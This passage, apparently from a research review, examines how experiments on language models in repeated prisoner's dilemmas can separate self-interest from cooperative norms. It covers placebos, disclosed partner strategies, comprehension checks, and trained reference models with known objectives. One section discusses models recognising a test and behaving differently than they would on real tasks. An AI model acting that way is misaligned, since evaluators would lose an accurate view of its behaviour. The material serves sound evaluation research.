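The placebo also changed the estimated strategies. Huynh and colleagues first checked whether a player's ten moves exactly matched Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay Lose-Shift. If several strategies matched, or none did, they assigned one using a neural network trained on artificial matches in which the true strategy was known. The network classified 98% of new examples correctly when errors were rare and 81% when a fifth of the moves were errors.

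Grok's share of Always Defect fell from 66.5% at the smallest scale to 7.8% at ×10, while its share of Always Cooperate rose from 18% to 82%. Scaling the payoffs did not change the equilibrium threshold, and because the last round was announced, self-interested players should have defected in every round at every scale. In an experiment that lowered the threshold, the same shift would look like strong evidence of self-interest.

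The labels for conditional strategies are much weaker. About 95% of the players labelled Tit-for-Tat and 97% of those labelled Win-Stay Lose-Shift matched none of the four strategies exactly, so the network had assigned the nearest one. The four did not include Grim or any strategy that cooperates until a certain round and then defects, even though the prompt announced the last round. Huynh and colleagues therefore treat each label as describing which strategy a player resembles.

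They also found that the five models in their main analysis based their moves more on their own previous move than on their partner's. A rule against defecting on a cooperator depends only on the partner's previous move, but this finding may be weak evidence against the models following such a rule, because the calculation pools players described as selfish with players described as cooperative. If one group mostly defects and the other mostly cooperates, a player's previous move will predict its next one even if neither group bases its choices on that move.

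A payoff experiment should include a placebo cell for each model and compare its effect with that of the payoff change. In one such placebo, doubling the baseline penalties changed cooperation by 1 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest payoff in Pal and colleagues' cost sweep also doubles, from 10 to 20. GPT-5's move towards Always Defect in that sweep appears much larger than 10 points, so larger numbers alone probably don't explain it, though nobody has run the placebo on GPT-5.

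### Separating welfare from a rule

Raising T from 5 to 8 distinguishes a player who values both players' points equally from one with a rule against defecting on a cooperator. With R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, exploiting a cooperator now yields a joint total of 8 points, while mutual cooperation yields 6. The first player should therefore defect on a cooperator. It should also cooperate with a defector, because that yields a total of 8 points, while mutual defection yields only 2.

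The prediction is clearest if the prompt states what the partner has already chosen in the current round. If both players move at once, two copies of a player who maximises the joint total would each want to do the opposite of the other. If they can't coordinate, they could each settle on cooperating with probability 0.75, which an observer might mistake for a norm that is followed imperfectly.

The value of δ should be low. At T = 8, self-interested players need δ ≥ 0.71 for steady cooperation, but they can take turns exploiting each other once δ reaches 0.14. The predictions below are for δ = 0.10, which is too low for either. The rule-follower in the table retaliates against defectors.

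| | T = 5, partner cooperated | T = 5, partner defected | T = 8, partner cooperated | T = 8, partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-interest** | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| **Equal weight on both players' points** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| **Rule against defecting on a cooperator** | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Guilt weight of 0.5** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |

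The result also holds for some unequal weights. In a single round at T = 8, a player who puts any weight between 0.14 and 1 on the partner's points should exploit cooperators and cooperate with defectors. Few other motives would produce this pattern, so it would be good evidence of concern for the joint total.

None of the payoff experiments above can show this, because exploiting a cooperator never yields a higher joint total than mutual cooperation. In the sweep by Pal and colleagues, exploitation yields a joint total of 10 + x and mutual cooperation yields 20, so exploitation at most equals it, at x = 10. Mutual cooperation gives the highest joint total in every treatment used by Dreber and colleagues and at every scale used by Huynh and colleagues.

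Strong guilt is harder to separate from a rule, because a player with a guilt weight of 0.63 or more still won't exploit a cooperator at T = 8. Raising T further increases the weight required. If Lu and colleagues' estimate of 0.61 for GPT-4o is right, the model should start to exploit cooperators once T exceeds about 7.7, whereas a model that follows a fixed rule should cooperate at any T. An experimenter could test this by comparing payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0 with the usual payoffs doubled (10, 6, 2 and 0). The largest payoff is 10 in both games, but a player with a guilt weight of 0.61 would exploit a cooperator only in the first.

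## Misunderstanding, beliefs about the partner and recall as rival explanations

An experimenter can infer a model's motive from its response to a change in δ, the ending or the payoffs only if the model understood the change. Even if it did, it may cooperate below the threshold because it expects unusual behavior from its partner, is repeating advice it has read, or gives the points no weight. Any of these can produce the same steady cooperation as following a norm.

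### A misread horizon

Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always defected in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament when matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round. In one of the rare matches it opened by cooperating, it wrote that the match had "an expected duration of 4 rounds", citing the 75% chance of ending. The correct figure is 1/0.75, or about 1.33 rounds. Four rounds would be correct for a 25% chance of ending, so Gemini apparently treated the chance of ending as the chance of continuing.

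Nothing in Payne and Alloui-Cros's summary of the prompt explains the mistake. The prompt stated the chance of stopping, and Gemini repeated the 75% correctly and then worked out the wrong length from it. The error reverses the comparison that a self-interested player has to make:

| Player's expected points against Grim | δ = 0.10 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperating** | 3.33 | 4.00 | 12 | 30 |
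| **Always defecting** | 5.11 | 5.33 | 8 | 14 |

Gemini was playing at δ = 0.25 but reasoned as if δ were 0.75, where cooperation yields a higher payoff than defection against a partner who reciprocates. Someone who saw only the move could have attributed it to a norm.

Such errors explain little of Gemini's play. Gemini cooperated in only one of the 146 cases where a labelled explanation from this tournament mentioned the horizon. In an explanation from the tournament with a 25% chance of stopping, it correctly gave the average as four rounds, so a model that converts the probability wrongly on one occasion can still get it right on another.

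Models can misread the history too. GPT-4o mini once wrote that both players had cooperated in all four rounds so far, although its partner had just defected, and then cooperated. In the data, this move looks like forgiveness. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe such mistakes as very rare.

### Comprehension questions and their limits

Players can pass a quiz on the rules, the obvious control for misunderstanding, and still sometimes fail to apply them. Before 100 students played against robots in *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy and colleagues required them to pass a quiz on the payoffs, the robot's response in various situations and the effect of δ on the length of a match. Even so, 52% of the students later cooperated at least once after defecting in the same match. This could only lose them points, because the robot was going to defect for the rest of the match, and the screen showed them its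 next move. About a quarter made this mistake in at least three of the 13 matches that lasted more than one round.

It is better to ask a model how many points it can expect from always cooperating and from always defecting. To answer, it has to turn δ into a match length, predict the partner's reaction and use the right payoffs. At δ = 0.10 against Grim, the correct answers are 3.33 for cooperating and 5.11 for defecting, so Gemini's misreading would have shown up immediately.

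The experimenter can ask the model to calculate the expected points from cooperating and from defecting. Asking in separate calls leaves the play undisturbed but only shows how often the model gets the answer right in general. Asking just before the move shows whether the model understood the game in that run, but the calculation draws attention to points and could push the model towards defection. To check for this, the experimenter can run the matches both with and without the question. If the question reduces cooperation at δ = 0.10 but not at δ = 0.90, where the correct answer favours cooperation, it probably corrected a mistake. If cooperation falls in both conditions, the question has made the model less cooperative whatever the incentives. A model that calculates both values correctly at δ = 0.10 and still cooperates has not misunderstood the game.

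### What the partner might do

Below the equilibrium threshold, a self-interested player gains nothing by playing Grim, but it might cooperate if it expected a more unusual partner. Suppose it believes its partner will defect in round 1 as a test, then cooperate for good if the player cooperated in that round and defect for good if it didn't. With the usual payoffs, a player that cooperates in round 1 loses 1 point, but it can then exploit the partner by defecting, which earns 5 points a round instead of 1. This is worthwhile once δ reaches 0.20.

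The belief is far-fetched, but the calculation gives an upper limit on what a player could expect to gain by cooperating. Cooperation loses at least 1 point in the current round and gains at most 4 points in each later one. At δ = 0.10, the expected later gain is at most 0.44 points, so cooperation lowers a player's expected score whatever the player believes about the partner. At the δ of 0.25 used by Payne and Alloui-Cros, a sufficiently strange belief could still justify cooperation. In matches of known length, ordinary beliefs are enough to justify it before the last round.

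One way to deal with beliefs is to ask about them. In *Beliefs, learning, and personality in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Gill and Rosokha (2020) asked people what strategies they thought others were using. An experimenter could ask a model the same question and check whether its move is the best reply to its stated belief. But the stated belief may not be the one behind the move, so it is safer to tell the model what the partner will do.

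### A partner whose strategy is known

Duffy and colleagues did this with people. The payoffs were T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, so the equilibrium threshold for δ was 0.50. Each student played 24 matches against a robot that they knew was playing Grim, four at each of six values of δ (0.10, 0.25, 0.33, 0.40, 0.67 and 0.70). Students would have earned the most by defecting throughout the 16 matches below the threshold and cooperating throughout the other eight.

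Students opened with cooperation in 9.5% of matches at δ = 0.10 and in 76% at δ = 0.70. Duffy and colleagues compared this with estimates from earlier experiments in which people played each other. For the same values of δ, those estimates rise from 45.5% to 56% among beginners and from 16% to 63% after 25 matches. People thus respond more strongly to δ when they don't have to guess what the partner will do.

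But only two of the 100 students made the best choice every time. The students cooperated more with almost every increase in δ, rather than switching at the threshold. In a regression over all rounds, cooperation was 47 percentage points higher at δ = 0.40 than at δ = 0.10, although defection was the better choice at both. A gradual response from a model is therefore compatible with self-interest combined with imperfect calculation.

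The January 2026 version of the study adds a group of online workers and a second group of students. At δ = 0.10, the online workers cooperated in 26% of opening moves and these students in 15%. Duffy and colleagues consider altruism towards a computer program unlikely. If they are right, mistakes alone can produce cooperation rates of 10% to 26% when δ is far below the threshold, so a similar rate in a language model would be weak evidence of a norm.

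The prompt can tell the model that the other player cooperates until the model defects and then defects in every later round, and a script can play exactly that strategy. This gives a self-interested model one best reply in every cell, even where δ is between 0.50 and 0.60. Saying only that the partner is an algorithm is not enough. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024), people played against learning algorithms that either imitated humans or maximised profit, and the theoretical threshold predicted their behaviour better against the profit-maximising ones. But according to Duffy and colleagues, the players in that line of work did not know exactly what strategies the algorithms followed, so they still had to guess.

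Disclosing that the partner is a script can remove a motive the experimenter wants to detect. Duffy and colleagues used a robot partly to remove concern for the other player. A model with a norm against exploiting people or other agents might not apply it to a script. The experimenter can disclose the same strategy in two versions of the prompt, one in which a real recipient gets the partner's points and one in which nobody does. A self-interested model should play both versions alike. If a model cooperates at δ = 0.10 only when someone receives the points, it is probably taking that recipient into account.

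### Textbook advice

Gemini's explanation has another problem besides the arithmetic. It recommended Tit-for-Tat as a strategy that had "proven to be highly effective" and called it nice, retaliatory and forgiving, the same terms researchers use to praise it when writing about Axelrod's tournaments. Its success there depended on long matches. A model that has learned the advice without its conditions may follow it at any δ.

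Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorisation cannot explain their results, because the models faced unfamiliar opponents, including each other, and played differently from one another although they had presumably been trained on the same literature. These are reasonable arguments against a single memorised routine, but they do not rule out several pieces of memorised advice, such as reciprocating in a long match and defecting in a short one. A model that picked between them could behave much like Gemini.

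To test for recall, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered the familiar game. In their standard version, T was 6, R was 4, P was 2 and S was 1, and matches lasted 16 rounds. One variant kept these payoffs but renamed the moves Stag and Hare, after the stag hunt, another well-known game. A second kept the original names but used stag hunt payoffs, with 6 points each for mutual cooperation and 4 for defecting on a cooperator, so that exploiting a cooperator no longer paid. A third changed both. The table gives each model's average total over five matches against a copy of itself, with the simplest of their prompts:

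| | Standard game | New names | New payoffs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3** | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| **Mistral Large** | 61.4 | 52.6 | 66.2 | 96.0 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 49.4 | 40.8 | 84.4 | 71.8 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking** | 32.0 | 33.0 | 68.0 | 96.0 |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 36.8 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 46.6 |
| Steady mutual cooperation | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
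| Steady mutual defection | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

Georgousis and colleagues appear to have swapped the captions for the new names and the combined change, and the table above corrects for this. The results captioned as the new names alone include averages of 96, but two players who always cooperate get only 64 each with those payoffs. Some averages are also imprecise. Claude Sonnet 4's average of 84.4, for example, has a standard deviation of 26 over five matches.

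The models in the first row cooperated fully under either set of names, so the word "cooperate" does not explain their cooperation. But textbooks also give advice about "Stag" and "Hare", so neutral letters would be better labels.

The scores of 96, which Georgousis and colleagues treat as a sign that these models respond to incentives, would also result from a habit of cooperating, because the new payoffs make cooperation more attractive. Matches against a partner that alternated between cooperating and defecting, whatever the model did, are more informative. With the standard payoffs, always defecting earns 64 points against such a partner. DeepSeek R1 earned 62.6, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 54.2 and Llama 52.0. The two cooperative models may have reciprocated even though this lowered their scores, or they may have been slow to notice the pattern.

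A test for memorised cooperation must put the model in a game where the usual advice loses points, such as a match at δ = 0.10 against a disclosed Grim partner. Unfamiliar payoffs such as 48, 34, 20 and 13 make the game harder to recognise and give the same thresholds as 5, 3, 1 and 0. A model that knows the prisoner's dilemma well may still identify it from the order of the payoffs.

A model could have learned either a norm or advice from text, so the origin of the behaviour doesn't separate the two, but the model's response to a correction does. Advice to play Tit-for-Tat is about earning points, so a model following it for that reason should drop it after calculating that it loses points, while a model with a norm should keep playing it.

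### What the points are for

If a prompt does not state an objective, the model may have no reason to prefer a higher score. The sample prompt that Affonso prints, for example, includes a description of the game and a request for a choice, but no objective. A model that cooperates in the last round under this prompt forgoes points, but if points have no value to it, even a very weak preference for being agreeable could explain its cooperation.

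Telling the model to maximise its points removes the ambiguity, but then the experiment measures how well it pursues an assigned goal. A less intrusive check is to offer the model a choice between 3 and 5 points, under the same description but with no other player involved. A model that takes the 5 points almost every time but cooperates in the last round of a match is giving up points it takes when alone. If the model is indifferent between 3 and 5 points when alone, the threshold calculations don't apply to it.

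The aim can be unclear in another way. Georgousis and colleagues told their models to maximise their points, but also that they were playing "against" another player. A model that treats the game as a contest would try to finish ahead, and always defecting guarantees that it never finishes behind.

### Recognising a test

A model that recognises an experiment may behave differently from one that believes the situation is real. If it thinks someone is assessing its character, it may cooperate at every δ and look norm-driven. If it thinks the prompt is a game theory exercise, it may switch to defection at the threshold and look self-interested. In both cases, the experimenter learns what the model considers a good answer, which may differ from what it would do when doing real tasks.

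Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that models recognise the game. In the explanations that Payne and Alloui-Cros collected, models name the prisoner's dilemma and discuss its standard strategies. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* explicitly told each model that it was a student playing for money. Affonso used neutral letters for the moves, and Georgousis and colleagues renamed the moves, but both still told the model that it was playing a game. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama stayed stable under new names, which suggests that recognising the standard labels has little effect on them. We can't tell from these scores how suspecting a test affects the models, because they had as much reason to suspect one under either set of names.

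An experimenter could compare the usual abstract game with a workplace task that has the same payoffs, such as two purchasing agents who each decide every week whether to honour an informal agreement. The new story may bring its own norms, which would make a difference in average cooperation hard to interpret, so it is more useful to vary δ within each story. If cooperation stays high at δ = 0.10 in the abstract game but falls sharply in the purchasing task, the result from the game cannot support a claim about a general norm. The experimenter can also show the model the prompt in a separate call and ask whether it looks like a test. Even if the model cooperates more on prompts it identifies as tests, the wording could explain both the higher cooperation and the model's answer.

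### Written reasoning as evidence

Without Gemini's written explanation, nobody would have known why it cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros also argue that such explanations are part of how the model decides. The model writes its reasoning before its move, in the same output, so the reasoning can influence the move. They cite Gemini's error as evidence, since the model would probably have defected if it had calculated the length correctly. They make the same argument about GPT-4o mini's misreading of the history.

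Both cases fit that account, but they also fit a model that was already inclined to cooperate and produced an argument to support it. One output can't show whether the inclination or the argument came first. An experimenter could take Gemini's explanation, change its figure of four rounds to 1.33, and have the model continue from there many times. If it then defected, the figure mattered to the decision. A simpler test is to ask for the move with and without reasoning.

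Payne and Alloui-Cros also cite correlations between the models' explanations and their moves. After a defection, GPT-4o mini retaliated in 76% of the cases in which its explanation discussed the partner's likely strategy, and never otherwise. But one of the two models that labelled the explanations counted any reasoning based on the partner's past moves as discussion of the partner's strategy. An explanation of a retaliation will almost always mention the defection, so the correlation partly follows from that definition. The situation can also affect both the explanation and the move. In the tournament that kept reintroducing a random player, Gemini cooperated in 93% of the cases in which it mentioned the horizon and in 14% of the 22 in which it did not. It may have had less reason to mention the horizon once it had decided to punish its partner.

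Statements about values are harder still to check. Affonso reports that the Claude models referred to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. This could mean that they value cooperation for itself or that they have learned how people justify it. "Mutual benefit" could express a norm, concern for the partner or a plan to earn more points. A single explanation can also be unrepresentative. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 explained why it forgave a defection, but it rarely forgave defections.

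Written reasoning is therefore more useful for finding misunderstandings than for establishing motives. A reader can spot a wrong match length or history by checking the reasoning against the prompt, but can check a stated motive only against the model's choices in other cells.

### A habit of defecting

The opposite mistake is to credit a model with careful self-interest because it defects below the threshold. A model that always defects will pass every test of this kind, and so would GPT-5 Nano, which defected in nearly every round of Affonso's games. It may have been following the textbook advice to defect in a single-round game, which doesn't hold for repeated games.

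In experiments by Georgousis and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking scored exactly 32 points in every match against a partner that always defected under the simplest prompt, so it defected in all 16 rounds. By their measure, it understood its partner from round 1. But it chose its first move before seeing any of its partner's moves, so it must have defected by default.

Their stag hunt payoffs test whether such a default persists without the temptation to defect. With these payoffs, cooperating is the better choice if the partner has at least a one in three chance of cooperating. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking raised its score from 32 points to 68, so it responded to the incentives at least in part. DeepSeek R1 averaged only 43.8 of a possible 96. It may have defected out of habit or because it expected its copy to defect. Disclosing the partner's strategy would have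 ruled out the second explanation.

A model can also defect because it misjudges how long the match will last. In a match with a 10% chance of stopping after each round, Claude 3 Haiku wrote that the match had a high probability of ending and that it should therefore consider the immediate payoff. Its partner chose at random, so defecting was the right move anyway, but the same reasoning would have lost it points against a partner who reciprocated.

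Even people who know that their partner plays Grim sometimes defect above the threshold. In the study by Duffy and colleagues, students defected in about a quarter of opening moves at δ = 0.70. Some cooperated at first and then defected in the round they guessed would be the last. Since every round had the same chance of being the last, defecting on such a guess lowered their expected earnings.

To identify a habit of defecting, an experimenter needs a cell in which defection is clearly the worse choice for a self-interested player, such as δ = 0.90 against a disclosed Grim partner. A model that cooperates there and defects at δ = 0.10 is responding to incentives. If a model defects in both cells, its defection at δ = 0.10 is no evidence that its choice depended on future payoffs.

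## Models whose objective is known, used to check the test

Comprehension questions and disclosed partners help show that a model understood the game, but not that the test would detect self-interest. If every model kept cooperating at δ = 0.10, they might all be following a norm, or something in the prompt might make any model look norm-driven. An experimenter can check by giving some models a known objective, running them through the same cells and comparing the estimated strategy shares with those expected under that objective.

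Simulating programmed strategies checks only the estimator. Running the test on a language model with a known objective also checks the prompt and whether the model can work out what that objective requires.

The check also helps interpret intermediate results. Suppose models trained to care only about their own points still cooperate in 15% of matches at δ = 0.10 because they make mistakes. Suppose also that models trained on a norm cooperate in 95%. A model of unknown motive that cooperates in 55% would fall halfway between them. Without these reference rates, an experimenter might mistake 15% cooperation for a weak norm.

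### Objectives stated in one sentence

The simplest way to give a model an objective is to state it in the prompt. Pal and colleagues added one of nine sentences to their "several rounds" prompt and again asked each of their five models for a move in every situation. The models adopted these strategies, where Forgiver cooperates except right after being exploited:

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
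|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | Always Defect | Always Defect | Always Defect | Always Defect | Grim |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | Always Defect | Always Defect | Always Defect | Always Defect, except in some opening moves | Always Defect, except in some opening moves |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | Nearly Always Defect | Nearly Always Defect | Nearly Always Defect | Randomised Win-Stay Lose-Shift | Grim |
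| "Think about winning" | Nearly Always Defect | Nearly Always Defect | Nearly Always Defect | Randomised Win-Stay Lose-Shift | Grim |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | Always Cooperate | Forgiver | Always Cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | Similar to Forgiver | Close to Always Cooperate | Similar to Forgiver | Similar to Forgiver | Similar to Forgiver |
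| "Think about fair outcomes" | Similar to Forgiver | Close to Always Cooperate | Similar to Forgiver | Similar to Forgiver | Similar to Forgiver |
| "Be a saint" | Always Cooperate | Always Cooperate | Always Cooperate | Always Cooperate | Forgiver |
| "Play like a pro" | Win-Stay Lose-Shift | Little change | Little change | Little change | Grim |

The altruistic instructions worked largely as the theory predicts. A player with strong concern for its partner should always cooperate, and four of the five models did so when told to be a saint. The instruction not to exploit is close to a rule against defecting on a cooperator. The rule applies after mutual cooperation and after a model has exploited its partner. Models given this instruction cooperated in the first situation and almost always did in the second. But Claude and GPT-4o also played Always Cooperate under this instruction, so we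 can't tell from their strategies which of the two objectives they had been given.

Adding "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt turned three models that had mostly opened with cooperation into near-constant defectors. This result is more surprising because the original prompt already defined the model's final reward as its total points over all rounds.

A far-sighted self-interested player has little reason to play this way. If "several rounds" means three on average, δ is 0.67, and Grim is worth trying if there is at least a one in three chance that the partner is playing it. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so a pessimistic player could open with defection. Pessimism is harder to justify after a round of mutual cooperation, because the partner has just shown that it isn't an unconditional defector. If that partner plays Grim, continuing to cooperate yields an expected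 9 points, while defecting yields 7. Defecting then makes sense only if the player thinks the partner is unlikely to retaliate or the match is about to end.

The same three models also defected when told to get more points than the other agent. Always Defect serves that different objective even when it leaves the player with far fewer points than cooperation would. The models may have read "maximize" as an instruction to compete, or considered only the current round. In either case, an experimenter who used the "maximize" instruction to create a self-interested reference model would find that it plays Always Defect even where cooperation would earn it more points, and might wrongly conclude that the test cannot detect a response to future rewards.

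Prompts can also fail in the opposite direction. Lu and colleagues used a system prompt to tell GPT-4o that it was either purely self-interested or partly Kantian, without giving it a formula. It cooperated at high rates under both descriptions, and its choices depended on the payoffs much less than either description implies. GPT-4o therefore almost always defected under one description of self-interest and cooperated at high rates under another, though the games were different.

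The tournaments by Payne and Alloui-Cros come closer to a successful check. When told to maximise its total score, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating at δ = 0.25, as a far-sighted player might. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating under the same instruction, so stating an objective in the prompt doesn't ensure that a model can act on it.

### Training GPT-4o on computed choices

After the persona prompts failed, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o, one on choices computed for a self-interested player and the other on choices computed for a player with a Kantian weight of 0.5. With the usual payoffs, that weight removes the temptation to exploit a cooperator.

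Each copy received 400 examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma, all with different payoffs. The player could be either the first or the second mover, so it had to choose an opening move and a reply to each possible move by its partner. The examples used partner cooperation rates from the earlier human experiment, in which 33% of people opened with cooperation, 28% cooperated after the other player had cooperated and 11% cooperated after the other player had defected. In four-fifths of the examples, the best strategy differed from the one that other motives, such as altruism or inequity aversion, would lead to.

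One example for the self-interested copy has T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34. As second mover, the player should defect whatever the first mover did, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. As first mover, it can expect 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting, so it should cooperate. The training text spelled out these steps before giving the answer.

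Lu and colleagues then tested both copies on the six prisoner's dilemmas that they had used to estimate GPT-4o's guilt weight:

| Cooperation rate | Opening move | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o before training** | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| **Self-interested copy** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Kantian copy** | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The two trained copies respond to a cooperator in clearly different ways. A second mover in a single-play game has no future rounds to consider and already knows the partner's move, as does the second mover in the last round of a sequential match. This difference is the best evidence that such a condition can distinguish known objectives, though it comes from the type of game used in training.

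The opening moves do not distinguish the copies. In the game with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, the self-interested copy always opened by cooperating, even though its stated beliefs made defecting worth about 50 points and cooperating about 28. A model trained on self-interest can therefore open with cooperation against its own interest. Lu and colleagues suspect this happened because they selected too many examples in which cooperating first was the best choice.

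The Kantian copy's objective also predicts some defection. If both players exploit cooperators and are equally likely to move first, each averages (T + S)/2, which exceeds R in the game just described. The copy cooperated with a cooperator in only 32% of sessions there. By the same utility formula, it should also have exploited cooperators at payoffs of 90, 55, 20 and 10, because universal cooperation is only slightly better for both players in that game, which doesn't outweigh the 35 points a player gains by exploiting. But the copy cooperated every time, so it had learned the objective only roughly.

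Self-interest also transferred poorly to other games. In a trust game, where the player can keep a shared gain or return part of it, the self-interested copy returned part 55% of the time, although keeping everything would have left it with more. In an ultimatum game, it always rejected an offer of 15 points when rejection left it with 10.

### Recovering the weights

Lu and colleagues applied their estimator to both copies. Since they had chosen the weights used to generate the training examples, the results show how closely the whole procedure recovers a known objective:

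| | Envy, target | Envy, estimated | Guilt, target | Guilt, estimated | Kantian weight, target | Kantian weight, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-interested copy** | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.17 |
| **Kantian copy** | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The estimated Kantian weight is much higher for the copy trained to have one, as it should be. But the self-interested copy's estimated guilt and Kantian weights are each more than 15 standard errors above zero. If these estimates were accurate, they would lower its equilibrium threshold in the usual repeated game from 0.50 to about 0.09. A researcher who didn't know how this copy had been trained could conclude that it had strong moral concerns.

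Part of the error probably comes from incomplete training. GPT-4o started with an estimated guilt weight of 0.61, and the self-interested copy's generosity in the trust game suggests that some of its earlier tendencies remained. Some of the error may also come from difficulty separating the motives. Lu and colleagues point out that the Kantian weight is hard to identify when a model expects others to behave as it does, because the outcome it expects is then the same as the outcome if both players acted alike. The standard errors do not capture either problem, which is another reason to treat the original GPT-4o's estimates cautiously.

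### Repeated pricing

Lu and colleagues also had the copies set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds, with three runs for each pairing and prompt. The equilibrium price in a single round was 1.47, while 1.93 would have given the firms the highest joint profit. Keeping prices high thus resembles mutual cooperation, and undercutting resembles defection. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other encouraged exploration and noted that a lower price sells more. The average prices over the last 20 rounds were:

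| | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Two copies of the original GPT-4o** | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| **Two self-interested copies** | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| **Two Kantian copies** | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Changing the prompt moved the price by 0.20 to 0.31, while the two trained pairs differed by only 0.09 under one prompt and 0.04 under the other. The self-interested copies' prices are consistent with their objective under both prompts, because patient selfish firms can sustain either high or competitive prices.

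The Kantian copies' low prices are harder to explain. The utility in their training examples counts only the player's own payoff, and both firms earn more if both charge a high price. In this market, a Kantian weight of 0.5 gives a single-round price of about 1.71, well above the selfish price of 1.47. Under the undercutting prompt, the Kantian copies charged even less than 1.47. Lu and colleagues nevertheless consider the low prices consistent with a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. The copies may have associated morality with fair treatment of customers, which their training objective did not include.

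### Rewarding points, a rule or the joint total

Lu and colleagues taught their models by example. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, instead let a model play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and rewarded its moves. They used Gemma 2, a small open-weight model from Google with two billion parameters, and proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that makes rewarded replies more likely. The reward for each round depended on the objective:

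| Objective | Reward in round t |
|---|---|
| **Selfish** | The model's own points in round t |
| **Deontological** | −ξ if the model defects in round t after its partner cooperated in round t − 1, otherwise 0 |
| **Utilitarian** | The model's points plus its partner's points in round t |

Here ξ is a fixed penalty. Several strategies can avoid every penalty under the deontological reward, including Tit-for-Tat, Always Cooperate and, if the partner never cooperates, Always Defect. An experimenter who uses a model with this objective as a reference should therefore check how often it breaks the rule when the partner has cooperated, rather than expect a particular strategy share.

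The model with the selfish reward learned to defect even against Tit-for-Tat. Like the models that Pal and colleagues told to maximise their points, it failed to act as a far-sighted player would in a long match. One possible reason is that training linked each move mainly to the points from the same round. A model trained this way gets no credit for preserving future cooperation, so its effective objective is short-sighted even if the stated one is not. The selfish-reward model would be a suitable reference for a cell with δ = 0.10 but not for one with δ = 0.90.

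Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models in four other two-player, two-move games. Some of the moral behaviour carried over. But the utilitarian model kept cooperating in a game where mutual defection gave both players the most points. A player who wanted the highest joint total would have defected. The model had apparently learned to choose the cooperative move, which had always raised the total in training.

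In principle, training could also teach a model to prefer a move's symbol or its position in the prompt. Such a model would choose the same symbol at any δ, so in an experiment with fixed labels it would look like a model following a norm. Randomising the labels and the order of the payoffs guards against this mistake, for both trained reference models and models of unknown motive.

A later workshop paper, *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), discusses combining predefined rewards like these with reward models learned from data.

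### Strengthening the norm while the payoffs stay the same

An experimenter can also make a norm more prominent, without giving the model an objective, by including a moral reason to cooperate in the prompt. If cooperation partly reflects norms, it should then rise. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Each game had a neutral version and three versions with a moral context: honouring a contract to report earnings truthfully, protecting users' privacy and making a product safe for the environment.

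The partner either always cooperated or always defected. In half of the conditions, the simulation ended early if the model's payoff fell below a set level. The models received no explicit goal. The table shows the average cooperation rate, which in the public goods game means the share of its funds that the model contributed:

| | Neutral version | Moral contexts |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini** | 33% | 76% |
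| **GPT-4o** | 20% | 68% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 34% | 56% |
| **Llama 3.3** | 20% | 49% |
| **o3-mini** | 20% | 47% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 18% | 30% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 6% | 23% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 1% | 15% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 0% | 8% |

A moral description raised cooperation in all nine models, by 8 to 48 percentage points. Backmann and colleagues report that the type of game, certain moral contexts and, for some models, the partner's behaviour were strongly associated with differences in cooperation. They did not vary the payoffs step by step within a game, so we can't tell from their results how large a temptation would cancel the effect of a moral context.

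The moral contexts also bring in people outside the game. In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, two companies choose whether to train their models on data that violates users' privacy. If neither does, each gets half of the new users, but if only one does, it gets 75% and its competitor gets 25%. The shares add up to 100% either way, so concern for the companies' joint total gives no reason to prefer mutual cooperation. A model that cooperates here may be protecting the users, which is a different motive from refusing to exploit a partner.

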